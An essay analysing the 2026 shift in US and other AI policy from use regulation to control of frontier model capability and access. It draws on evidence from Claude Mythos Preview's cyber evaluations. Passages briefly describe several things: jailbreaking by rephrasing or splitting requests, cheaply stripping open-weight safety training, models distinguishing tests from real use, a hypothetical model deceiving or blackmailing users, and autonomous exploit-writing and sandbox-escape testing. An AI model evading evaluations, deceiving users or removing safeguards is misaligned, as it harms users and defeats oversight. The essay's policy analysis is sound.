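# From regulating AI in use to controlling frontier AI capability and access to it

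## How governments regulated AI before 2026

AI regulation consists of the laws, orders and official standards through which governments try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Until 2026 most of it concerned how AI was used, such as whether an employer's software discriminated against applicants, whether somebody published a fake nude image, or whether a company misled its customers. Governments seldom claimed authority over which models a company could build or who could have access to them. In 2026 the United States and China began to claim that authority over the most capable models. The American change contradicted what the government had been telling the industry for more than a year.

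The models at issue are general-purpose, meaning one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, so the models that qualify change over time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for model size or training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This works as a description, but lawmakers still have to specify which models a rule covers.

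### From chips to users

Building a frontier model starts with buying a very large number of computer chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, developers train on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

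Chips are also the easiest part of the chain for a government to control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that this is because advanced training takes many chips, large numbers of them are detectable, they can be counted, and their supply chain is concentrated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that they sit in large data centres that use a lot of power. A government can therefore decide who may buy chips, as the United States does with its export controls against China, or make data centre owners report the chips they have. This control is weaker than it was. Bengio and colleagues describe ways of spreading a training run over several data centres, and distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. Both help developers who own fewer chips.

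The developer next collects text, images and code from across the internet and cleans the collection, and can remove dangerous material while doing so. During pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and each time it makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. A government could require developers to give notice of a large training run, or to get a licence before starting one. American companies had to give notice for a while under President Biden, but they have never needed a licence.

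Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that record the strengths of its connections. The weights and the model's architecture together make up a working model, so anyone who copies the file and has enough hardware can run it. At this stage, a government could set security standards to prevent theft of the weights, or restrict their publication and transfer abroad.

The company now has to choose how to give people access to the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell API access, where customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. The company can then watch for misuse, cut off a customer or tighten its safeguards, and a government can tell the company whom to serve. Or the company can publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Businesses with sensitive data can then run the model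 on their own machines, and academic researchers can study its internals. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall published weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and misuse happens where the developer cannot see it. A government that wants to control who uses an open-weight model therefore has to act before the company publishes the weights.

The last stage is the application. Another company may connect to the model through the API and build a customer service chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Most people use the model only through products like these. The government can regulate the product, the company that sells it, or the person using it. It can also require safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its safeguards should make it refuse, has become harder, but that users still sometimes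 succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

### Rules before and after release

Under most consumer and discrimination law, a company can release a product without permission, and a regulator or court decides whether the company broke the law only after someone is harmed. Drug makers, by contrast, need permission before they sell a drug.

Researchers proposed an arrangement for AI similar to the drug makers' several years ago. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considered requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, similar to the licences in other high-risk industries. Because someone might steal or leak a model before the company applied for that licence, the paper also suggested a licence for development, which might depend on protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. It reserved both licences for models that could seriously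 endanger public safety. A year later, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cited a small literature on licences and on duties for companies that supply computing power, but Congress enacted none of these proposals.

The case for waiting until after release to regulate AI is that regulators then know what the harm is. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that moves early may entrench a rule that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Waiting is tolerable when harms arrive one at a time and a court can order compensation, but much less so when a single irreversible release could do great damage. However, checks before release can miss a dangerous ability because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

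### Rules on uses and harms

American civil-rights law forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, even when they use software to rank job applicants. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), restated the principle that using AI "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". The order named hiring, housing and healthcare as areas where AI had deepened discrimination. The law applies regardless of the model's capability, so a crude scoring formula and a frontier model get the same treatment if they produce the same unlawful result.

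Colorado went further and passed a law aimed specifically at "algorithmic discrimination". Congress addressed a different harm in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which outlaws publishing intimate images of people online without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Even this fairly narrow law has critics. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* repeats a warning by the magazine's Elizabeth Nolan Brown that officials could use the law to pressure technology platforms.

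DHInsights counts more than 700 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and at least 18 states that enacted substantive AI laws. A few laws covered the models themselves. The European Union's AI Act put binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, although regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, apply to frontier developers. Both state laws are disclosure laws. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* explains that neither gives a regulator the power to halt a deployment.

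Governments otherwise relied on promises from companies. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, and that they would protect unreleased model weights. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries went further. They promised to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. On paper, this was stricter than anything in American law. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

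Companies can change the rules they set for themselves. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026), a commentary from NYU Stern, gives the examples of Anthropic, which had overhauled the Responsible Scaling Policy containing its safety commitments, and OpenAI, which had dissolved its alignment team.

### The American position up to spring 2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the closest the US federal government had come to supervising frontier models. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. The definition depended on a model's underlying capabilities, so a model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

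Biden used the Defense Production Act, a statute on supplies for national defence, to make AI developers report to the government. They had to disclose current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Until the Commerce Department settled on a definition, developers had to report if the compute they used for training exceeded a set threshold.

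The reporting section required companies to inform the government, but it did not give the Commerce Department power to refuse a training run or delay a release. Biden also asked for a public consultation on open weights, noting both the benefits to innovation and the danger that users would remove the safeguards.

The order lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with the other items on a list of 78 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". He also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

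The White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In the plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration wrote that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It called the decision whether to release a model openly or keep it closed "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan also addressed dangerous capabilities, and Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed its section on having the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks. The plan assigned much of the testing work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that cannot issue regulations (Steptoe, *National Security and the AI Action Plan*).

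The administration then moved against state AI laws. In the White House's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and singled out Colorado's discrimination law, which he said might force models to give false answers. He ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that the order did not strike down any state law. Only Congress or the courts could do that, so Trump also commissioned a legislative proposal.

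That proposal was the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March. It is a set of non-binding recommendations to Congress, as the lawyers Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) stress in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Much of it calls for new federal law, for instance on child safety and on digital replicas of people's voices and faces. On frontier development, however, the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body with power to make AI rules, and to rely instead on existing sector regulators and industry-led standards. It also wanted states barred from regulating AI development at all, and from penalising a developer when somebody else breaks the law with its model.

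Supporters saw this as consistency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that it showed a "try-first" approach rather than a "regulate-first" one. The argument for this approach is reasonable. Fifty different state regimes are hard for start-ups to comply with, a medical regulator understands medicine better than a new AI agency would, and industry standards can change faster than formal rules.

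Sector regulators are a poor fit for general-purpose models, which don't belong to any one sector. NYU Stern argues that the arrangement might oversee familiar applications well enough but leave nobody in charge of a general-purpose model that helps with bioweapons or carries out cyberattacks by itself. This seems right, although the White House did ask Congress to make sure that security agencies could understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, in consultation with the developers. It did not propose any power to hold a model back.

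In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose on its own to give the model only to a limited group of organisations that could use it for defence. Just Security observed that no regulator could have required this restriction and that no government could have stopped a general release.

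In June 2026, the administration appeared to reverse course. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Trump, in Executive Order 14409, asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The legal change was smaller than the change of direction. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) noted that the scheme was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration had also not been lenient with every AI company before June, having designated Anthropic a supply chain risk only weeks before the March framework.

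The industry had relied heavily on being left alone, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). By mid-June, Thierer, who had praised the March framework, was talking of a "vibe shift", in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). RANE reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted.

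## Governing what AI does and governing what AI can do

Use regulation sets rules on how people apply AI and on the harm it causes, and officials mostly enforce these rules once a system is on the market. The laws on biased hiring software and fake nude images are examples. Capability governance is government control over whether a company may build or release a model with certain abilities, and over who may use it. Neither label is an established legal term.

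Whether use regulation applies depends on what a person or company does with AI. Under capability governance, the government regulates the model itself, based on what it can do or on a proxy such as training compute, even if nobody has done anything wrong. The two approaches therefore differ in timing, because a court usually hears about a harmful use after it has happened, while a government that wants to keep a capability from people has to act before they get it.

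The two approaches also apply to different people. Use regulation can reach every business that builds AI into a product or relies on it, whereas capability governance reaches very few companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms producing frontier systems at five to ten. Courts, civil-rights agencies and consumer regulators enforce use regulation, while in the United States export officials and security agencies have so far handled capability. A court can award compensation or send somebody to prison, while an official who governs capability can refuse permission, delay a release or restrict the list of customers.

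These are tendencies, and timing is the least reliable of them. In 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments, before anyone suffered harm, for any AI that could materially affect somebody's access to a job, a loan or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the wording was broad enough to cover an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The bill was still use regulation, because its requirements depended on what the AI was for.

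Capability governance covers two powers. Existence control lets officials stop or delay the training of a model. Access control limits who may use or obtain a model that already exists. A ban on release counts as access control because the company still has the model, so its staff can use it and a thief can steal it. Existence control avoids those problems, but officials have to act on a forecast because they can't test a model before it is trained.

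### An unsettled term

The phrase "AI capability governance" has meant several things. It appears in the subtitle of Watson's *Beyond Compute* (2025), which is about measurement. Watson wanted to replace training compute as the yardstick for regulation with a weighted score of 13 factors, in which compute would count for 7% and unexpected abilities and autonomy for 11% each. *Beyond Training* (2026) attributes a broader usage to Bengani, for whom a capability-governance framework combines compute regulation, tiered audits and international cooperation. More generally, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, found that debates in the field often lack clarity about their key concepts.

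The idea predates the phrase. In May 2023, *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* proposed a capability threshold below which industry would lead and the regulator would respond, with the roles reversed above it. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* told the White House science office that deploying frontier models, and potentially developing them, might one day require a licence. Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* used the name "AI Oversight" for a comprehensive federal regime over such models.

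*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers the closest match to the division between existence and access. It describes a chain of five stages: development of an ability, diffusion to users, use, initial harm and wider impact. It calls measures that act on development or diffusion "capability-modifying interventions" and treats measures at later stages as adaptation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) likewise separates how capable a system may become from who may obtain it, and criticizes arguments about open and closed models for conflating the two.

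By July 2026 the press was describing the practice without naming it. Li (2026) wrote in *AI's new gatekeepers* that governments increasingly wanted a say in when companies release frontier systems, who may use them and which abilities should stay restricted.

### One model, two approaches

Suppose a company trains a model that finds unknown flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. A hospital's technicians could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, but a criminal could use it to break into those systems. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), addresses both what such a model does and what it can do, in adjoining sections.

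In section 4 Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is a form of use regulation. The main statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, already makes unauthorised access a crime, with or without AI. A criminal can buy access to a model like anyone else and breaks no computer-crime law until the attack begins. Investigators then have to find the culprit, who may be in a country that will not cooperate.

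The hospital could also sue, but the intruder may have no money, and a claim against the developer would probably be hard to win if the intruder had bypassed the model's safeguards. California's legislature tried to strengthen developers' liability with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", and let the state attorney general seek damages if they did not. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that critical harms meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, far more than a single hospital break-in would normally cause.

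In Section 3 of the order, which covers access, Trump ordered a classified test of models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models pass the threshold. The developer of such a model can then show it to the government first and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. Elsewhere in the order, he told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate. A hospital might therefore get a model before criminals do, which could give technicians time to fix security holes first, but every defender who is not on the list also has to wait.

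All of this depends on the company's agreement. Trump expressly ruled out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, Fried wrongly writes that the order requires companies to give the government access before deployment.

Trump also did not limit training. Existence control would have meant intervening before the model learned to find flaws. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses rules of this kind, under which a government would set limits on when companies could develop AI above a specified level of capability.

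### Sorting the instruments

Some instruments are hard to classify as governing either what AI does or what it can do. President Biden's reporting rules targeted capable models and applied before release, but they blocked nothing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release, but these did not cover every frontier company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a bill, H.R. 6356, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. This requirement would work like a licence only if an official could refuse the release when the results were bad. Otherwise, the company would still decide. These measures are better called information duties. They may well be a step towards control, because an official cannot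 sensibly refuse a model that nobody has tested.

Chip export controls are hard to classify for a different reason. According to the unsigned commentary *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* (2026), the 2022 rules depend on a chip's performance, destination, user and intended use, not on any AI model. But they make it harder for Chinese companies to train frontier models, so they work as an indirect existence control on foreign developers without restricting American training.

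European law combines the two approaches. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act puts duties on the makers of powerful models and separate ones on the organisations that deploy AI. The EU's AI Office can also demand documents from model makers and evaluate their models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

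It also matters who holds the power. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) compares two "kill switch" bills in Congress. One would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models, and the other, from Senator John Kennedy, would leave the switch with private actors. The second is not government control in any useful sense. Neither is the "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. As Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, no public authority receives reports or imposes sanctions under it.

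| Instrument and status | Trigger | Strongest effect | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US computer-crime law, in force | Unauthorised access to a computer | Prosecution | Use regulation | Federal Register |
| Texas HB 1709, 2025 bill | AI that affects access to jobs, loans and similar | Risk plans and impact assessments | Use regulation that starts before harm | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
| EU AI Act duties on deployers, enacted | Use of a high-risk system | Human oversight, monitoring, logs | Use regulation | Wang |
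| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety plans and damages | Hard case: liability for makers of capable models | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
| Biden's reporting rules, revoked 2025 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports on training and tests | Hard case: information duty | *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* |
| NIST agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | A major new model | Government testing before release | Hard case: voluntary information | Congressional Research Service |
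| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92, enacted | A general-purpose model | Demands for documents; evaluations | Hard case: information duty | RUSI |
| US chip export rules of 2022 | Chip performance, destination, user and use | Refusal of an export licence | Indirect existence control abroad | *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* |
| US export control on closed model weights, 2025, never enforced | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Refusal of an export licence | Access control on paper | *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* |
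| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | Classified test of cyber ability | Early government access; joint choice of partners | Access control by consent | Federal Register |
| Commerce Department order to Anthropic, June 2026, since lifted | Two named models and users' nationality | Suspension of access | Access control in use | RUSI |
| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | A frontier model | Order to slow or halt | Existence control, if it reaches training | Fidler and Kristoffersen |
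| "Morally binding" commitment, September 2026 | A company's signature | Internal controls and audits | Neither | Görgen |

### The case for treating capability separately

The main argument for governing what AI can do is that some harm cannot be undone after a model is released. A court can order an employer to stop using a biased hiring program, but nobody can recall the published weights of a frontier model.

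Safeguards built into a model's weights can be removed once the weights are public. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A model can therefore pass its tests and later be modified into versions that would fail them, and no regulator checks those versions before they are used. Toh and Jain apply this argument only to frontier models, and think the benefits of openness outweigh the risks for weaker ones.

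*Frontier AI Regulation* gave related reasons in 2023: developers may not know about a dangerous ability when they release a model, they cannot reliably stop misuse once many people have the model, and models can spread quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are generally sceptical of regulating models, add a case that regulating use handles badly. If a model has learned in training to deceive or blackmail its users, giving those users legal duties does little good, because they are the victims and would struggle to detect the problem.

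Some writers also want a separate category so that everything else can be regulated less. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues for concentrating on abilities that create new threats, such as helping small groups design pathogens, and leaving "boring AI" like scheduling software to existing law. But the line can be hard to draw, as in Frazier's own example of privacy. Software that infers a pregnancy from someone's shopping may be a new capability or only a stronger form of an old intrusion, and Frazier accepts that reasonable people could disagree.

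### The case against

The most serious objection to governing capability through the model is that an AI system's abilities do not depend on the model alone. RUSI cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that, by Anthropic's account, automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The group used a commercially available model with its own scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and breaks up its work. A rule about the model would have missed much of what made the attack possible. Using more computing power when a model runs can also increase its abilities, which is why *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* (Goemans et al., 2026) argues that governance should reach beyond the model.

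Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the large developer as a company, for example one that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, rather than regulating models or their uses. That would cover failures that come from neither a model nor its users, such as careless vetting of staff who could sabotage the company's systems. This is a good argument about whom a statute should cover, but it doesn't remove the distinction between governing use and governing capability, because officials supervising the company would still have to decide whether they can stop it from training or releasing a model.

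Limits on capability can also restrict beneficial uses. Bernardi and colleagues observe that a model without knowledge of virology might be less useful to a terrorist, but also to a student or a scientist fighting disease. The limits also get harder to apply as training gets cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A fixed ability threshold would eventually cover small firms and perhaps individuals. ARI's *After Mythos* points out that abilities also spread through published research, open weights and unauthorised copying, which no single developer controls. Bernardi and colleagues would keep these limits, but they also want governments to prepare society for abilities that spread anyway.

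Companies were restricting access to AI models years before governments began to take part in such decisions in 2026. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, and published larger versions in stages while sharing the model with selected partners. Jack Clark, then its policy director, expected that the technology could be used for disinformation within a year or two if it matured. RUSI therefore treats the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 as the consolidation of an old business practice. That seems correct about the companies, but OpenAI made its 2019 decision on its own and could have reversed it the next day.

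### What kind of access, and who decides

Access to an AI model is usually a matter of degree. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) base their position paper, *Model Access Should Be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, on this idea. They distinguish access by which part of the model someone can reach, such as its weights or outputs, what they may do with it, and which group they belong to. A member of the public might only be allowed to send questions, while an outside auditor might also be allowed to inspect or retrain the model.

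Kembery and colleagues argued that allowing too much or too little access to AI models is harmful, and that nobody has enough evidence to avoid both mistakes. If a developer is careless about access, a dangerous model can spread worldwide and cannot be recalled, and officials lose track of who is using it. If access is too tight, useful applications are never built, power concentrates in a few hands, and safety researchers cannot study the models. They wanted evaluators to test how risk changes with the type of access, and companies to publish their criteria for widening or withdrawing it, with regulation left until later. By contrast, the Commerce Department gave no public technical explanation when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, according to Fried.

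RUSI explains decisions like that through securitisation, a term from security studies. Officials securitise an issue when they present it as a threat to survival, urgent enough to justify exceptional measures and fewer decision-makers. The usual expectations of debate and disclosure then no longer apply. Hurel sees signs of this in the habit of calling models "capabilities" and in the renaming of government testing bodies, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. She accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but objects that a small group now decides who may use it, on terms outsiders cannot see. Europe's AI Office can also require access to models, but under published law, whereas the American threshold is classified.

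Hurel expects three consequences. First, access will fragment, because each company and government sets its own tiers and those left out have no obvious way to appeal. Second, other countries will be excluded and will turn to their own models or to Chinese open-weight ones, as Singapore's national programme has done with Alibaba's Qwen. Third, she expects capture, by which she means that each company will bargain with the government alone. A company that officials have just called a supply chain risk is in a weak position to refuse a "voluntary" request.

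Fidler and Kristoffersen have a similar worry, that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. But securitisation describes how a government decides, and capability governance does not have to work that way. Congress could, for example, pass a licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal. A government can also invoke national security constantly without ever stopping a release.

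### Tests for a real shift

A government has moved from regulating AI use to governing AI capability only if its officials can order a company not to train a model, not to release it or not to serve certain customers, and the company has to obey. Executive Order 14409 does not meet this test by itself. Informal pressure is harder to judge, as when OpenAI limited who could first use GPT-5.6 at the administration's urging. Such pressure should count if the company would have faced a real penalty for refusing, but outsiders can seldom establish that.

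For policy to have shifted toward controlling AI capability, the government must also have used its power to do so. The Commerce Department wrote an export control on closed model weights in January 2025 but then announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nothing changed in practice. Even a single use is weak evidence of a shift, especially if officials soon withdraw the order, because it may reflect a quarrel with one company.

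Finally, the trigger has to be what a model can do. Withdrawing a model because it has injured people is ordinary product regulation. Officials govern capability when they hold a model back because an evaluation showed it could hack, before anyone has used it in an attack. In practice they may have both reasons, which are hard to check if the evaluation is classified. Each of these tests must be applied separately to access to a model and to its existence, since a government may control who can use a model without having the power to stop a company from training it.

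## The evidence governments cite about frontier models

President Trump gave very little evidence for Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register text refers to "new national security considerations" but names no model, test or incident. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the release of Anthropic's Mythos partly motivated the order, and ARI reports that within days of the model's launch, senior federal financial officials met the heads of major American banks to discuss it. Advocates of stricter rules have been more explicit. ARI used Mythos to argue for independent oversight before release, and Just Security published an argument that regulators should be able to pause a deployment.

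These arguments combine claims that need different kinds of evidence. A laboratory test can show that a model is able to break into a computer. Showing that such models cause harm requires records of real attacks, and showing that restricting them helps requires a comparison with what happens without restrictions. Most of the published evidence is about what models can do.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

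A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something it shouldn't. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw the software's developers don't know about. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for zero-days. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in a short prompt, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and wrote a report with a demonstration of the flaw. The researchers assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain serious bugs, and used another copy to discard trivial findings.

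The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, for 27 years and would let a remote attacker crash machines running it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, the model found a 16-year-old flaw that years of automated testing had missed. But old flaws aren't necessarily dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues thought the one in FFmpeg would be hard to turn into a working attack.

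In all, they reported thousands of vulnerabilities that the model rated high or critical in severity. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the reports, agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and were within one level of it in 98%. If the remaining reports are as accurate, more than a thousand of the flaws are critical. However, Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review first, so the 198 may not be typical. Outsiders could check very little at the time, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic withheld details of the rest. It published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some of the withheld documents, which let readers confirm later that Anthropic had those documents in April, but not that the flaws in them were as serious as the company thought.

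Mythos Preview improved most over earlier models at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests, reports that the exploit test consisted of 250 trials on the JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox and other layers of protection. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models when the researchers removed those two flaws.

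A broader test gave a similar result. Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five, where five means complete control of the program's execution. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each reached level three once. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs.

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for hacking, and that its hacking abilities followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. This may matter more to a regulator than the number of flaws. If they are right, a company can't avoid the problem just by leaving hacking out of its training goals, and competitors that make their models better at programming should expect similar results. The same improvements also made the model better at fixing flaws.

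Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This suggests the model could help people who lack the skills to carry out attacks on their own. But engineers at an AI company aren't typical amateurs, and an anecdote doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

### What outside testers measured

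The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before its release and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It first used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

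Exercises like these test one skill at a time, so the institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

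The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. The model began with access to the network, faced no human defenders or defensive software, and was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on the computers that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the test provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

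A month later the AI Security Institute had tested a newer version of the same model. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence, since the difference could be luck. But this was the first completion of Cooling Tower, and it came from an update rather than a newly named model. A government that tests a model only once, before release, could miss a change like this.

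The institute also tracks a "time horizon", the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. These estimates are rough because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the institute has few human timings for those six. Both new models almost always succeeded on those six tasks, so the test can no longer measure the limits of their abilities.

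Anthropic's system card summarises tests by other outside partners, who are not named in its cyber chapter. In one test, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. In another, it found no new way out of a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) that was properly configured and had up-to-date patches. The second result qualifies the first, because it suggests that ordinary security maintenance still stopped the model at least some of the time.

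*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most careful attempt to put the public evidence together. It combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit security flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The jump in models' ability to exploit flaws therefore looks real, though its size is uncertain.

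Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. It found that, across 21 notable organisations, the number of published high-severity and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase coincided with the model's release, but also with a surge in spending, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its partners. If people look much harder for flaws, they will find more of them even with an older model.

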